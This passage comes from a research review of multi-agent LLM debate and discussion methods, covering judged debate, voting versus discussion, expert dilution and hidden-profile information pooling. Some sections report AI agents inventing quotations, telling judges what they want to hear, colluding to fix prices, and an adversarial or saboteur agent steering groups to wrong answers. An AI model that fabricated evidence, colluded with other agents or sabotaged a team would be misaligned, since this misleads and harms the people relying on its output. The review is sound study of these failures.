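When no text was hidden from the judge, the gains were small or absent. On the text questions, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) but made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. The weakest and strongest judges were both more accurate answering alone. Debate also made no significant difference on the questions with images. It beat consultancy throughout, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

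A review of 24 debates that the strongest judge had decided wrongly found that 12 were about logic puzzles. In 11 of these, the judge had made a logical error, often even after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. The other 12 debates were about questions that invite common falsehoods. Half of those questions were ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer won by choosing an interpretation that supported that answer.

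Open debate also has a drawback. On questions with a hidden text, the debater chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time. An opponent made the judge much more likely to notice a wrong choice than when the model advised alone, but it also talked the judge out of some right answers. At 88 per cent, an opponent improves overall accuracy only if the accuracy it adds on wrong choices is more than seven times what it takes away on right ones (0.88 / 0.12 ≈ 7.3). On these questions, the lone adviser led to more correct verdicts overall. An opponent is therefore less useful as the model becomes more reliable, unless the model's rare errors are very harmful.

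Both studies prompted their debaters rather than training them to win, which was the original purpose of debate. The models are also now old.

### What judges and debaters already believe

Judges often start with an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacterial and viral aerosols than surgical ones. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim or a single copy advised the participant, and all copies could cite reference sources. Participants judged the claim before and after the exchange.

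Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while accuracy with an adviser fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0. The difference was largest among people with mainstream views, whose accuracy rose from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent with debate and fell from 63.4 to 55.9 with an adviser. Sceptics improved with both. Their final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

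Debate mainly helped members of the mainstream group keep correct beliefs. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with an adviser. When an adviser argued against their correct initial answer, they kept it only 39.5 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that hearing two sides is safer than hearing one side that may be wrong, but weaker evidence that rivalry itself helps, because the debates also gave people the evidence for both answers. To isolate the effect of competition, Rahman and colleagues would have needed another condition in which a single neutral agent presented both cases.

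Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested four models on 145 moral and opinion questions. They defined a model's belief as its most frequent answer in five attempts, and kept only questions on which rewording didn't change any model's answer. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge, all four debaters were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs.

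Carro and colleagues interpret this as support for Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge tended to pick the same side of a question no matter which debater argued for it, with about 85 per cent agreement across repeated debates. If the judge and the debaters share beliefs, as models trained on similar data may, a debater defending its own belief will often be on the side the judge already prefers. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment couldn't measure accuracy.

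Carro and colleagues also found that models often switched to the side the judge would favour when the judge was described as someone likely to disagree with the debater's belief. A debater that chooses its own side should therefore be told nothing about the judge's opinions. When GPT-5-chat compared single arguments without being told who wrote them, it rated those that went against the writer's belief as clearer and more relevant, so a well-written argument is poor evidence that the model believes it.

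When debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. Kenton and colleagues had found no significant difference in accuracy between taking turns and writing simultaneously, perhaps because the last word matters less when a question has a right answer. Writing simultaneously avoids this bias without using more resources.

### The case against competition

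As in the bakery example, a debater that wants to win has no reason to report facts that hurt its own side. Economists study a similar problem under the name "cheap talk", which means messages that cost nothing to send, don't bind the sender and can't be checked.

Suppose a debater knows whether a bridge design is safe, and the judge knows only that the odds are even. The debater can send "safe" or "unsafe", and gets a point whenever the judge's verdict is "safe". If the judge believed the messages, the debater would send "safe" every time, even when the design was unsafe. The messages therefore carry no information, so the judge ignores them and is right half the time. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, and game theorists call this situation a babbling equilibrium.

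Now suppose the debater gets the point whenever the verdict is correct. There is then an equilibrium in which the debater is honest, the judge trusts it, and the verdict is always right. Babbling is still an equilibrium, because a debater gains nothing by being honest if the judge ignores its messages. A shared aim makes informative messages possible, but the agents must still expect one another to use them.

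Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the cases in between, where the sender and the receiver want similar but not identical things. In a standard version of their model, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to choose that number, and the sender wants the choice to be 0.05 higher. Even in the most informative equilibrium, the sender reveals only whether the number is below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47. If the gap between what they want reaches 0.25, the only equilibria left are babbling ones, in which the sender's message reveals nothing about the number. Kono and Kandori's (2021) corrigendum fixed errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself is right.

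A debate doesn't solve the problem just by having two senders with opposite aims. Suppose neither debater can prove anything, and the judge uses some rule to turn transcripts into verdicts. The debaters then have the same possible messages and payoffs whether the bridge is safe or not. Because one debater's gain is the other's loss, under best play the "safe" side wins with the same probability in both cases. The verdict is therefore unrelated to the truth, and if safe and unsafe bridges are equally likely, it is right half the time.

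For debate to work, something must make the truth easier to defend than a falsehood. Verified quotations can do this, because a debater can't produce a passage that isn't in the text. The truth can also be easier to defend if the judge can check a step in an argument, or if debaters argue less convincingly for what they don't believe. This fits the experiments, where the clear gains came when debaters could give verified quotations from a text the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues expect that without such a check, a debater could invent a story in which its answer is correct.

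Real debaters are not perfectly strategic. Some concede, perhaps because their developers trained them to be honest, among other things. Training them to win could make them better at both finding errors and hiding their own.

### Rivals that only sound competitive

A heated exchange may change very little. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three recent models discuss 50 opinion questions from international surveys. At each turn, the harness gave an agent a friendly instruction (seek common ground), a hostile one (stress-test each position and don't agree without a substantive reason) or no instruction about tone. Agents rated how much they agreed with the message they were replying to and gave their current answer to the question.

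The instructions strongly affected what agents wrote. Depending on the models and group size, agents reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3 per cent of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5 to 19.3 per cent under hostile ones. Another model read the replies without seeing these agreement ratings and mostly confirmed them. Yet agents' final choices matched their initial ones in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of comparisons. In a separate test, Qian privately told one agent to oppose the other's main conclusion. The other agent then changed its choice in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.4 per cent without the instruction.

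The study asked opinion questions, so it couldn't measure accuracy, and the agents may have been reasonable to keep their answers. It also had no judge and no prize for winning, so it tested a hostile tone but not the whole competitive structure. When a judge decides a debate, the debaters don't need to change their minds. But if the agents vote at the end, hostile instructions may make the transcript livelier without changing the result. Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools, since agents with the same prompt and similar knowledge rarely have anything new to tell each other.

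Copies of one model may stop competing with each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same good set prices and customers buy from the cheapest. Three to eight agents with identical costs each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

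Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion. The evidence is stronger for the private channel. For the other condition, Anthropic reports that prices were equal but not how high they were, and sellers that undercut one another down to cost would also end up with equal prices. The comparison with debate is imperfect because all sellers can profit from high prices, but only one debater can win.

Similarity between agents is the more relevant problem. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. Two debaters that think alike may overlook the same error, and then neither will raise it, however strong its incentive to win. Similar agents don't reliably cooperate either. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, they all betrayed one another at the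 same moment.

### Signs of failure in a transcript

Chen and colleagues often found invented evidence in their competitive debates, and it is the easiest sign to count. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, weaker debaters invented more quotations. The researchers flagged a quotation as fake if it was longer than seven words and had no overlap with the text. A designer with no source to check quotations against can't run this test and should be wary of using a competitive debate.

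Overconfidence is harder to assess from one transcript, because the designer has to compare stated confidence with actual accuracy on a set of questions with known answers. In Khan and colleagues' study, the human judges were underconfident, but their confidence was still informative. They were at least 75 per cent confident on 65 per cent of the questions, and those verdicts were right 94 per cent of the time. The model judges were overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, yet remained more than 98 per cent confident.

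Accuracy can also fall as rounds increase. With GPT-3.5 as judge, it dropped significantly after the second round. With stronger judges it held steady, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Extra rounds are therefore worth adding only if they improve accuracy on the task at hand, which the designer can check by asking the judge for a verdict after each round on the same test questions.

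A judge may also be ignoring the debate. If its verdicts nearly always match the answers it gives without one, the debate uses extra compute and adds little. Swapping the debaters' sides is another useful test, because a debater that wins with both answers is winning through skill at arguing, not because it is right.

When a judge picks the wrong answer, the debate transcript shows what to fix. If the transcript contains the decisive fact, as it often did in Kenton and colleagues' logic puzzles, the system needs a better judge. If the fact is missing, the debaters need better evidence or must search the evidence they have more carefully. In Khan and colleagues' debates, human judges erred most often because the debater with the right answer had chosen weak quotations.

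## Having agents exchange answers until they agree

In the most common form of multi-agent debate, the agents compare answers, revise them and vote, with no assigned sides and no judge to pick a winner. They could also vote on their initial answers, so the discussion is worth having only if it makes the vote more accurate.

### The procedure and its early results

As in the gem-counting example, each agent first answers alone. The agents then read one another's answers and reasons and revise their own, repeating this for a fixed number of rounds or until they agree. The harness then takes the most frequent answer.

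Du and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 exchange answers over two rounds. On arithmetic, one agent alone got 67 per cent right, a vote without discussion got 69 and the discussing group got 82. On grade-school word problems, the figures were 77, 81 and 85, so discussion beat voting by only four problems out of 100. The groups also wrote more accurate biographies of computer scientists. When the model was unsure of a fact, its copies tended to contradict one another, and the discussion often removed the fact. When all copies gave the same fact, it was very hard to persuade any of them to change it.

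In some of these discussions, every agent started with a wrong answer but the group still reached the right one, which a vote could not have done. In others, the agents settled on a wrong answer and confidently confirmed it to one another.

A later test casts doubt on discussion's lead over voting. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran the same kind of discussion with a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, on GSM8K, the source of those word problems. Discussion beat the vote by 75.3 to 67.0 per cent when their program extracted the final answers by the 2023 rules, which missed many correct answers. When the prompt required every agent to end with its answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0 to 88.7 per cent. This shows that faulty answer extraction alone can reverse the result, though it does not prove that the 2023 gains were an artefact, because the model was different.

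*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) used three different models (ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2). Each agent stated its confidence in its answer, and the harness grouped matching answers together with their reasons. To show what would convince each of the other agents, the harness also gave every agent examples of human explanations that had led them to correct a mistake. The discussion stopped when the agents agreed or after three rounds, and the final vote gave more weight to confident agents.

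On 100 common-sense questions from StrategyQA, the team scored 79.0 per cent. Claude 2 alone scored 73.7, and three copies of Claude 2 in Du and colleagues' debate scored 71.3. The team's weighted vote before any discussion scored 74.3, so nearly all the gain over Claude 2 came from the discussion. But without the example explanations, the final score was 74.5. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the examples, which require questions with known answers. The self-consistency baseline in the main results ran on ChatGPT, so those results don't show what Claude 2, the strongest member, would have scored with the same number of calls.

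### Separating the vote from the discussion

To measure how much it helped to have several agents, Choi and colleagues had five copies of a model answer alone and took a vote on the answers. The agents then discussed the question for two, three or five rounds and voted again, and the change from the first vote showed what the discussion added.

The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, GSM8K, professional medicine, formal logic, the likeliest continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), common sense (CommonsenseQA) and the choice of the more helpful or less harmful of two texts (HH-RLHF). In one arrangement every agent read every other agent's answer, in another each read only some, and in the last a central agent merged the answers. These are the average percentages correct, with two rounds of discussion:

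| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote before discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Discussion, all read all | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Discussion, each reads some | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Discussion through a central agent | 65.5 | 60.9 |

With Qwen, voting added 4.9 points, and even the best discussion then lowered the score by 3.1. Two rounds of discussion in which all agents read one another's answers required 15 answers per question, compared with five for the vote.

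The averages hide large differences between tasks. Qwen lost accuracy only on GSM8K and on arithmetic, where it fell from 99 to 76 per cent. On the other five benchmarks, the group in which all agents read one another matched or slightly beat the vote. Llama lost accuracy on five of the seven. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B and with GPT-4, each tested on fewer benchmarks, accuracy after this kind of discussion was within two points of the vote. These results support skipping the discussion in groups of identical agents, though they don't show that it always lowers accuracy.

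### Why discussion can leave the average unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of a discussing agent. Each agent keeps a tally of support for every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the tally. In each round, it adds one unit for every answer it reads, including its own last one. If a is the support for the right answer, n the size of the whole tally, m the number of answers read and c the number of those that are right, then

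new belief in the right answer = (a + c) / (n + m)

Suppose five identical agents face a question with two options. Each starts with three units of weight on the right answer and two on the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. They all answer, and then each reads all five answers.

| Right answers among the five | Probability | Each agent's new belief |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 |
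| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 |

On average three of the five answers are right, so the expected new belief is (3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6, the same as before. A round with more than three right answers raises everyone's belief and a round with fewer lowers it, but these changes cancel on average. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

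Before the discussion, at least three of the five agents are right 68.3 per cent of the time, so voting improves on a single agent's 60 per cent. Choi and colleagues prove that if the right answer is the most likely one, the vote becomes almost certain to choose it as the number of independent agents grows, even if its probability is below one half. If a wrong answer is the most likely, adding agents makes the vote more likely to choose that answer.

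The martingale result concerns an agent's average belief, so it doesn't by itself rule out a better vote after the discussion. In this example, the vote after one round is right 66.7 per cent of the time, slightly less than before, because the same lucky or unlucky set of answers has swayed all five agents. If each agent had started with a belief of 0.4 instead, the vote would have improved slightly, from 31.7 to 33.3 per cent.

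### What would break the balance

The result assumes that agents count every answer equally, however good the argument for it, and that each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. The second assumption holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when they are arranged in a line or a ring and read only their neighbours. In a group of different models, individual beliefs may drift, but the group's combined tally still stays level on average if all agents read one another and have equally large tallies, meaning they hold their beliefs equally firmly.

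Real agents also read arguments, and a correct argument may be easier to accept than a flawed one. Suppose that each right answer in the example counts for 1.5 units because its reasoning is sound. A round with three right and two wrong answers then raises each agent's belief from 0.6 to (3 + 4.5) / (5 + 4.5 + 2) = 0.65. If instead the wrong answers come with more persuasive arguments and count for 1.5 units, the belief falls to 0.55. Whether discussion helps therefore depends on which arguments the agents find convincing, and this can vary by task.

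Several later papers look for ways to make discussion favour the right answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected belief in the right answer rises if agents give more weight to confident peers and confidence correlates with being right. It also treats variety among the agents as a separate benefit, which raises the initial chance of success without changing how the discussion proceeds. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proposes training agents to criticise what they read, so that their own judgement moves them towards the right answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a 2025 theorem by Hu and others, which gives conditions under which discussion beats a vote, including that a correct answer is present at the start. The two theorems are compatible because they make different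 assumptions about the agents.

Choi and colleagues also checked their prediction against data and found that the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly level from round to round. However, the check seems to leave out the most important step, the first exchange. On arithmetic, the Qwen agents averaged 54.0 per cent in round 1, while the same model scored 81.4 per cent alone. This suggests that most of the loss occurred in the first exchange and that accuracy levelled off afterwards. On formal logic, average accuracy also fell from 49.4 per cent in round 1 to 40.5 per cent in round 5. Counting answers equally explains why discussion often fails to help, but losses this large suggest that agents sometimes gave wrong answers too much weight.

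### Right answers abandoned under peer influence

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tracked how individual agents changed their answers during discussion. They formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. Some groups used copies of one model and others mixed models. They compared each group's votes before and after two rounds of discussion. All ten groups did worse on CommonsenseQA after discussion, seven did worse on MMLU and four did worse on GSM8K. The largest loss was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0 to 28.0 per cent. Some mixed groups improved, including one GPT-4o-mini and two Llama agents, which rose from 88.4 to 92.8 per cent on GSM8K. Many of the changes were only a point or two, which is too small to mean much with samples of 100 questions, even though each test was repeated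 on five samples.

Having a majority of stronger models did not reliably prevent a group from losing accuracy. A group of two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Mistral agent lost about two points on both CommonsenseQA and MMLU. Overall, agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse, and they were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it.

Wynn and colleagues see this as evidence of social influence. That evidence is partly ambiguous, since a lone dissenter has good reason to doubt its answer, and even an agent that weighed the evidence perfectly would sometimes change its answer. The falling scores are harder to explain this way, because agents that judged the reasons well would have improved on average after reading them.

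Asking the agents to care about accuracy did not solve the problem. In one version, the prompt promised a payoff for each correct answer and told agents to maximise it. This gave them no new way to tell which answer was right, and they gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

### Teams that dilute their expert

Pappu and colleagues tested whether a team can make use of a member with more knowledge than the rest. Each team had four agents and followed the benchmark tests' procedure of four rounds of discussion and a final vote.

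In two of the tasks, *NASA Moon Survival* and *Lost at Sea*, agents rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, they rank four candidates for student body president. The score is the sum of the differences between each item's place in the team's ranking and its correct place, so lower is better. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and one agent received the expert information.

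| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

The last column is a control in which all four agents had the expert's information. They did about as well as one expert alone, so conversation itself did not cause the loss. Naming the expert gave a clear benefit only in the third task, even though the prompt included instructions to start from the expert's ranking and avoid compromise. On the Moon task, an automatic search for a better prompt reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone in that test. The winning prompt described copying the expert exactly as the safest strategy, which leaves little reason for discussion.

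The transcripts suggest how the knowledge was lost. In one Moon discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater should stay low in the ranking because the spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent praised these points, then proposed eighth place as a compromise. Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label such turns in conversations where the team knew who the expert was. The labels recorded whether the other agents deferred to the expert or proposed a middle position, and whether the expert held firm or gave way. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94 per cent of the labels.

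Teams whose members proposed more compromises fell further behind their expert on the Moon task (r = 0.55) and the president task (r = 0.69), while teams that deferred more did better. The pattern on *Lost at Sea* was weak and not significant. These correlations come from about 30 conversations per task, among teams with different mixtures of models, so part of the effect could come from a model that compromises often and is also bad at ranking. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they didn't compare models with and without that training.

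Larger teams fell further behind the expert in all three tasks, whether or not they knew who the expert was. But each team had only one expert, so going from two agents to eight also cut the expert's share of the team from a half to an eighth. The experiment therefore shows that adding uninformed members hurts performance, but it does not test whether larger teams would still do worse if the number of experts grew with team size.

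### The same teams on hard questions

On the five question-answering benchmarks, no agent received special information, and the teams included much stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their losses of 6.3 to 41.1 per cent were against the at-least-one-correct score, and without help they nearly matched the best single model everywhere except on MATH-500. Pappu and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' debate with the same models. The table gives percentages correct:

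| Benchmark | Vote, no discussion | Du-style debate | Team discussion | Team told who is strongest | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83 | 87 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73 | 80 | 76 | 83 | 78 |
| SimpleQA | 44 | 48 | 51 | 60 | 52 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 26 | 28 | 36 | 29 |
| MATH-500 | 61 | 70 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 |

Here both kinds of discussion beat the vote on every benchmark, contrary to most of Choi and colleagues' results, probably again because an equal vote gives weak agents too much weight. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 29 per cent alone and the other three scored 12.5 to 15. In a discussion, weaker agents could recognise a better answer and adopt it. But this mostly recovered accuracy lost by combining GPT-5 with weaker agents, a loss that a user could have avoided by running GPT-5 alone.

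Teams that were told which member was strongest on each question beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, though the lead on MATH-500 is too small to count for much. The hint was also unusually informative. Whenever at least one member had answered correctly on its own, the experimenters named a member that was right, and the prompt for SimpleQA described that member's answer as known to be correct. A team that always copied the named member would have reached the at-least-one-correct score. On Humanity's Last Exam that score is 47.5, but the team scored 36. The teams did use the hint, but on that benchmark they gained less than two thirds of its potential benefit.

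### A saboteur in the group

Compromising might at least protect a group from a bad member. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to harm the team's result, while no other agent had expert information. The teams' rankings became only slightly worse. Pappu and colleagues suggest that averaging reduces a saboteur's influence just as it reduces an expert's.

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave one of three agents, the adversary, a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and had it argue for that answer in every round. With most models, group accuracy fell as the discussion went on, and the other agents increasingly agreed with the adversary. GPT-4o resisted best. Adding agents or rounds gave limited protection.

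The experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Agents can partly accept a bad suggestion in a ranking by moving an item one or two places, whereas a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong. In a group of three, the adversary needs to persuade only one colleague to win the vote. It also defended a single wrong option, which can sound plausible, while arguing for the worst possible ranking of survival gear means persuading colleagues to put the most useful items last. The experiments also used different models, and the ranking experiment had only three runs per condition. Until someone tests the same models and the same kind of saboteur on both tasks, a designer shouldn't rely on compromise as a defence.

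### Checking and repairing a discussion

A designer should save every agent's answer before it reads anyone else's. The saved answers show, without a separate run, how the vote would have gone without discussion and whether any agent had the right answer at the start. According to *When Debate Helps* (2026), discussion is useful when a correct minority answer comes up and the final stage can verify it. If the right answer is often present at the start but loses the vote, checking the candidates with a calculator, a test or a source may help more than another round of discussion.

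On questions with known answers, the designer can then count corrections and losses separately, both as totals and as rates. Suppose agents start with 300 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and discussion fixes 20 of the wrong answers but spoils 30 of the right ones. The correction rate (20 per cent) is twice the loss rate (10 per cent), but the group ends up with ten fewer right answers. Agents that start out 75 per cent accurate have three right answers to lose for every wrong one to fix, so discussion improves their accuracy only if the correction rate is more than three times the loss rate. For the same reason, an opponent in open debate helps less as the debater becomes more reliable.

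Agreement reached through discussion is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement at the start, because the agents no longer answer independently. If a group becomes unanimous while its accuracy on test questions stays level or falls, its members are probably copying one another. A warning sign in a transcript is an agent that changes its answer without identifying an error in its earlier reasoning or citing a new fact.

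Some fixes make agents less likely to change their answers. Choi and colleagues had agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority, which raised Qwen's average after two rounds from about 73 to 76.3 per cent. This recovered most of what discussion had lost, but the plain vote still scored 76.9. In an idealised version, agents kept any right answer they gave, and the average rose above 82 per cent. That version requires knowing the right answers, so it only shows how much protecting them could gain. Pappu and colleagues let agents stay silent when they had nothing to add, which raised the unaided team's score on MATH-500 from 63 to 71 but lowered it on SimpleQA from 51 to 48.

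When members differ in ability, the more accurate ones should get more weight in the vote. For a question with two options and members that err independently, the best weight for a member with accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)). A member that is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and two members that are right 60 per cent of the time get 0.4 each, so the strong member should win even when both of the others disagree with it. The accuracies should come from test questions on the same subject, because agents' own statements of confidence are a poor substitute. Du and colleagues found that agents reported high confidence in answers that contradicted one another, and removing confidence from Chen, Saha and Bansal's method lowered its score by only 1.3 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

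## Pooling knowledge that only some agents hold

A vote, weighted or not, can only pick an answer that some agent already prefers. When agents hold different facts, the right answer may be one that none of them would give alone. The group can reach that answer only if the agents share what they know.

### An answer that no member starts with

Suppose four agents must choose between two suppliers, A and B. All four have read the same brochure, which lists four merits of A. Each has also read a customer report that no other agent has seen, and each report describes two merits of B that the other reports don't mention. All twelve merits matter equally.

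Each agent on its own knows four points for A and two for B, so all four vote for A, although together they know eight points for B and only four for A. Because no agent starts with the right answer, B, the question adds nothing to the at-least-one-correct score, and even a perfect arbiter choosing among the four answers would get it wrong. That score is the upper limit for methods that select one of the agents' initial answers, but a group that pools its facts can exceed it.

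Adding up the agents' tallies would not help, because the sum would count the brochure's four merits four times and favour A by 16 to 8. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes the same flaw in votes weighted by confidence, which treat the members' evidence as independent. In its example, three people all know the same two facts against a suspect, and each also knows a different fact in the suspect's favour. All three lean towards "guilty", so the weighted vote is "guilty" too, although the facts favour the suspect by three to two.

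The four agents don't have to share everything. If each mentions one private merit of B, every agent hears three new ones, adds them to the two it already knew, and prefers B by five to four. But if one agent mentions none, the other three are left with a tie.

Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, explained that ordinary conversation may not solve it because a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each agent mentions any given fact it knows with probability 0.3, a merit from the brochure comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, and a private merit with probability only 0.3. On average, the conversation then contains about 3.0 merits of A and 2.4 of B, so it favours A even if nobody is biased. Stasser and Titus also expected people to bring up facts that support their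 current preference, which makes the imbalance worse.

### What human groups do

To test this, Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight attractive attributes and the other two had four each. When every member read the full profiles, 83 per cent of groups chose A. In other groups, each member read about only two of A's good attributes but all four of A's bad ones. The members of each group still had the full profiles between them, and Stasser and Titus warned them that others might know things they did not. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose A.

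Discussion tended to strengthen the initial error. In the version where the facts pointed everyone towards the same rival, support for that rival rose from 61 per cent of participants before the discussion to 75 per cent after it. Lu and others later combined 65 studies of hidden profiles and, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found that groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the complete information. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of a decision depended only on how much unshared information the group discussed.

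Stasser and Titus had hoped that disagreement would draw out private facts, but their experiment did not support this. When the facts split the group between A's two rivals, 12 per cent of groups chose A, compared with 24 per cent when the facts pointed everyone to the same rival. The difference was not significant.

A later experiment did find a benefit from disagreement. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. When all members initially preferred the same wrong candidate, only 7 per cent of groups chose the right one. This rose to 26 per cent when members disagreed but were all wrong, and to 62 per cent when one member was already right. All 19 groups with full information chose correctly. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71 per cent of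 the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for those that agreed. Although most groups without a correct member still failed, disagreement helped even when nobody was right, probably because the members couldn't settle the matter by comparing preferences.

These members really did disagree. It is easier to assign people to argue for particular options, and Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that doing so led groups to bring up more shared and more unshared facts, though the balance between the two may stay the same.

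### The same failure in language models

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four community leaders must evacuate a village across a bridge, through a tunnel or up a hill. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up the hill. Only one leader knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these two facts rule out the bridge, though neither does alone. Between them, the other two leaders know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a fire has blocked the truck, which together rule out the tunnel. That leaves the hill, which cars can still reach by road. Much of the evidence is synergistic in the information-theoretic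 sense, so the leaders would gain little by exchanging conclusions instead of facts.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models. After group discussion, agents chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, with 67.1 per cent. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with full information and usually failed with partial information. The benchmark therefore shows how groups handle such tasks, but not how often they occur in real work.

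To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues added everything each agent knew to its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2. The agents could use the facts once they saw them, so the groups had failed mainly because their members did not share what they knew. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion after each round raised GPT-4.1's accuracy only to 24.1 per cent, since it could summarise only what the others had already disclosed.

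Telling agents to share information was less reliable than making them share it. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 20 to 24 per cent when prompted to be cooperative, 36.7 per cent when told that others might have different information, and 46.7 per cent when told to share everything. A single agent with all the facts scored 73.3 per cent. The standard prompt limited each message to one or two sentences, which may have encouraged agents to state a preference and stop. Still, in a task like the evacuation, each private fact fits into one sentence, and the agents had many rounds to mention it.

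A short protocol worked much better. In two rounds of exchange, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty. On the 18 tasks, accuracy rose to between 73 and 80 per cent with all three models tested. The protocol combined fact-sharing with criticism, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

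Telling one of four agents to be adversarial had no consistent effect. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three tasks from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent. Unlike the dissenters in the human experiment, an agent told to object may have no fact or preference behind its objection.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test with newer models. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, with 400 episodes per model. With Mythos 5, most agents in the group chose the better option in about 85 per cent of episodes. With the other models, this happened in only 17 to 36 per cent, less often than if the groups had tossed a coin. Single agents with all the facts were right almost every time, so Mythos 5 has closed most of the gap between groups and fully informed agents.

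### When sharing costs nothing

Agents in a hidden profile usually don't know that the others hold different facts. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), a public directory lists who holds each piece of information. Ten agents, all running on the same model, work for 20 rounds in a simulated company. They start with 100 pieces of information, such as department budgets, divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. Messages are free and unlimited, and an agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy. Every agent has instructions to maximise the group's total revenue, but its own revenue comes only from the tasks it submits, so it neither gains nor loses by helping.

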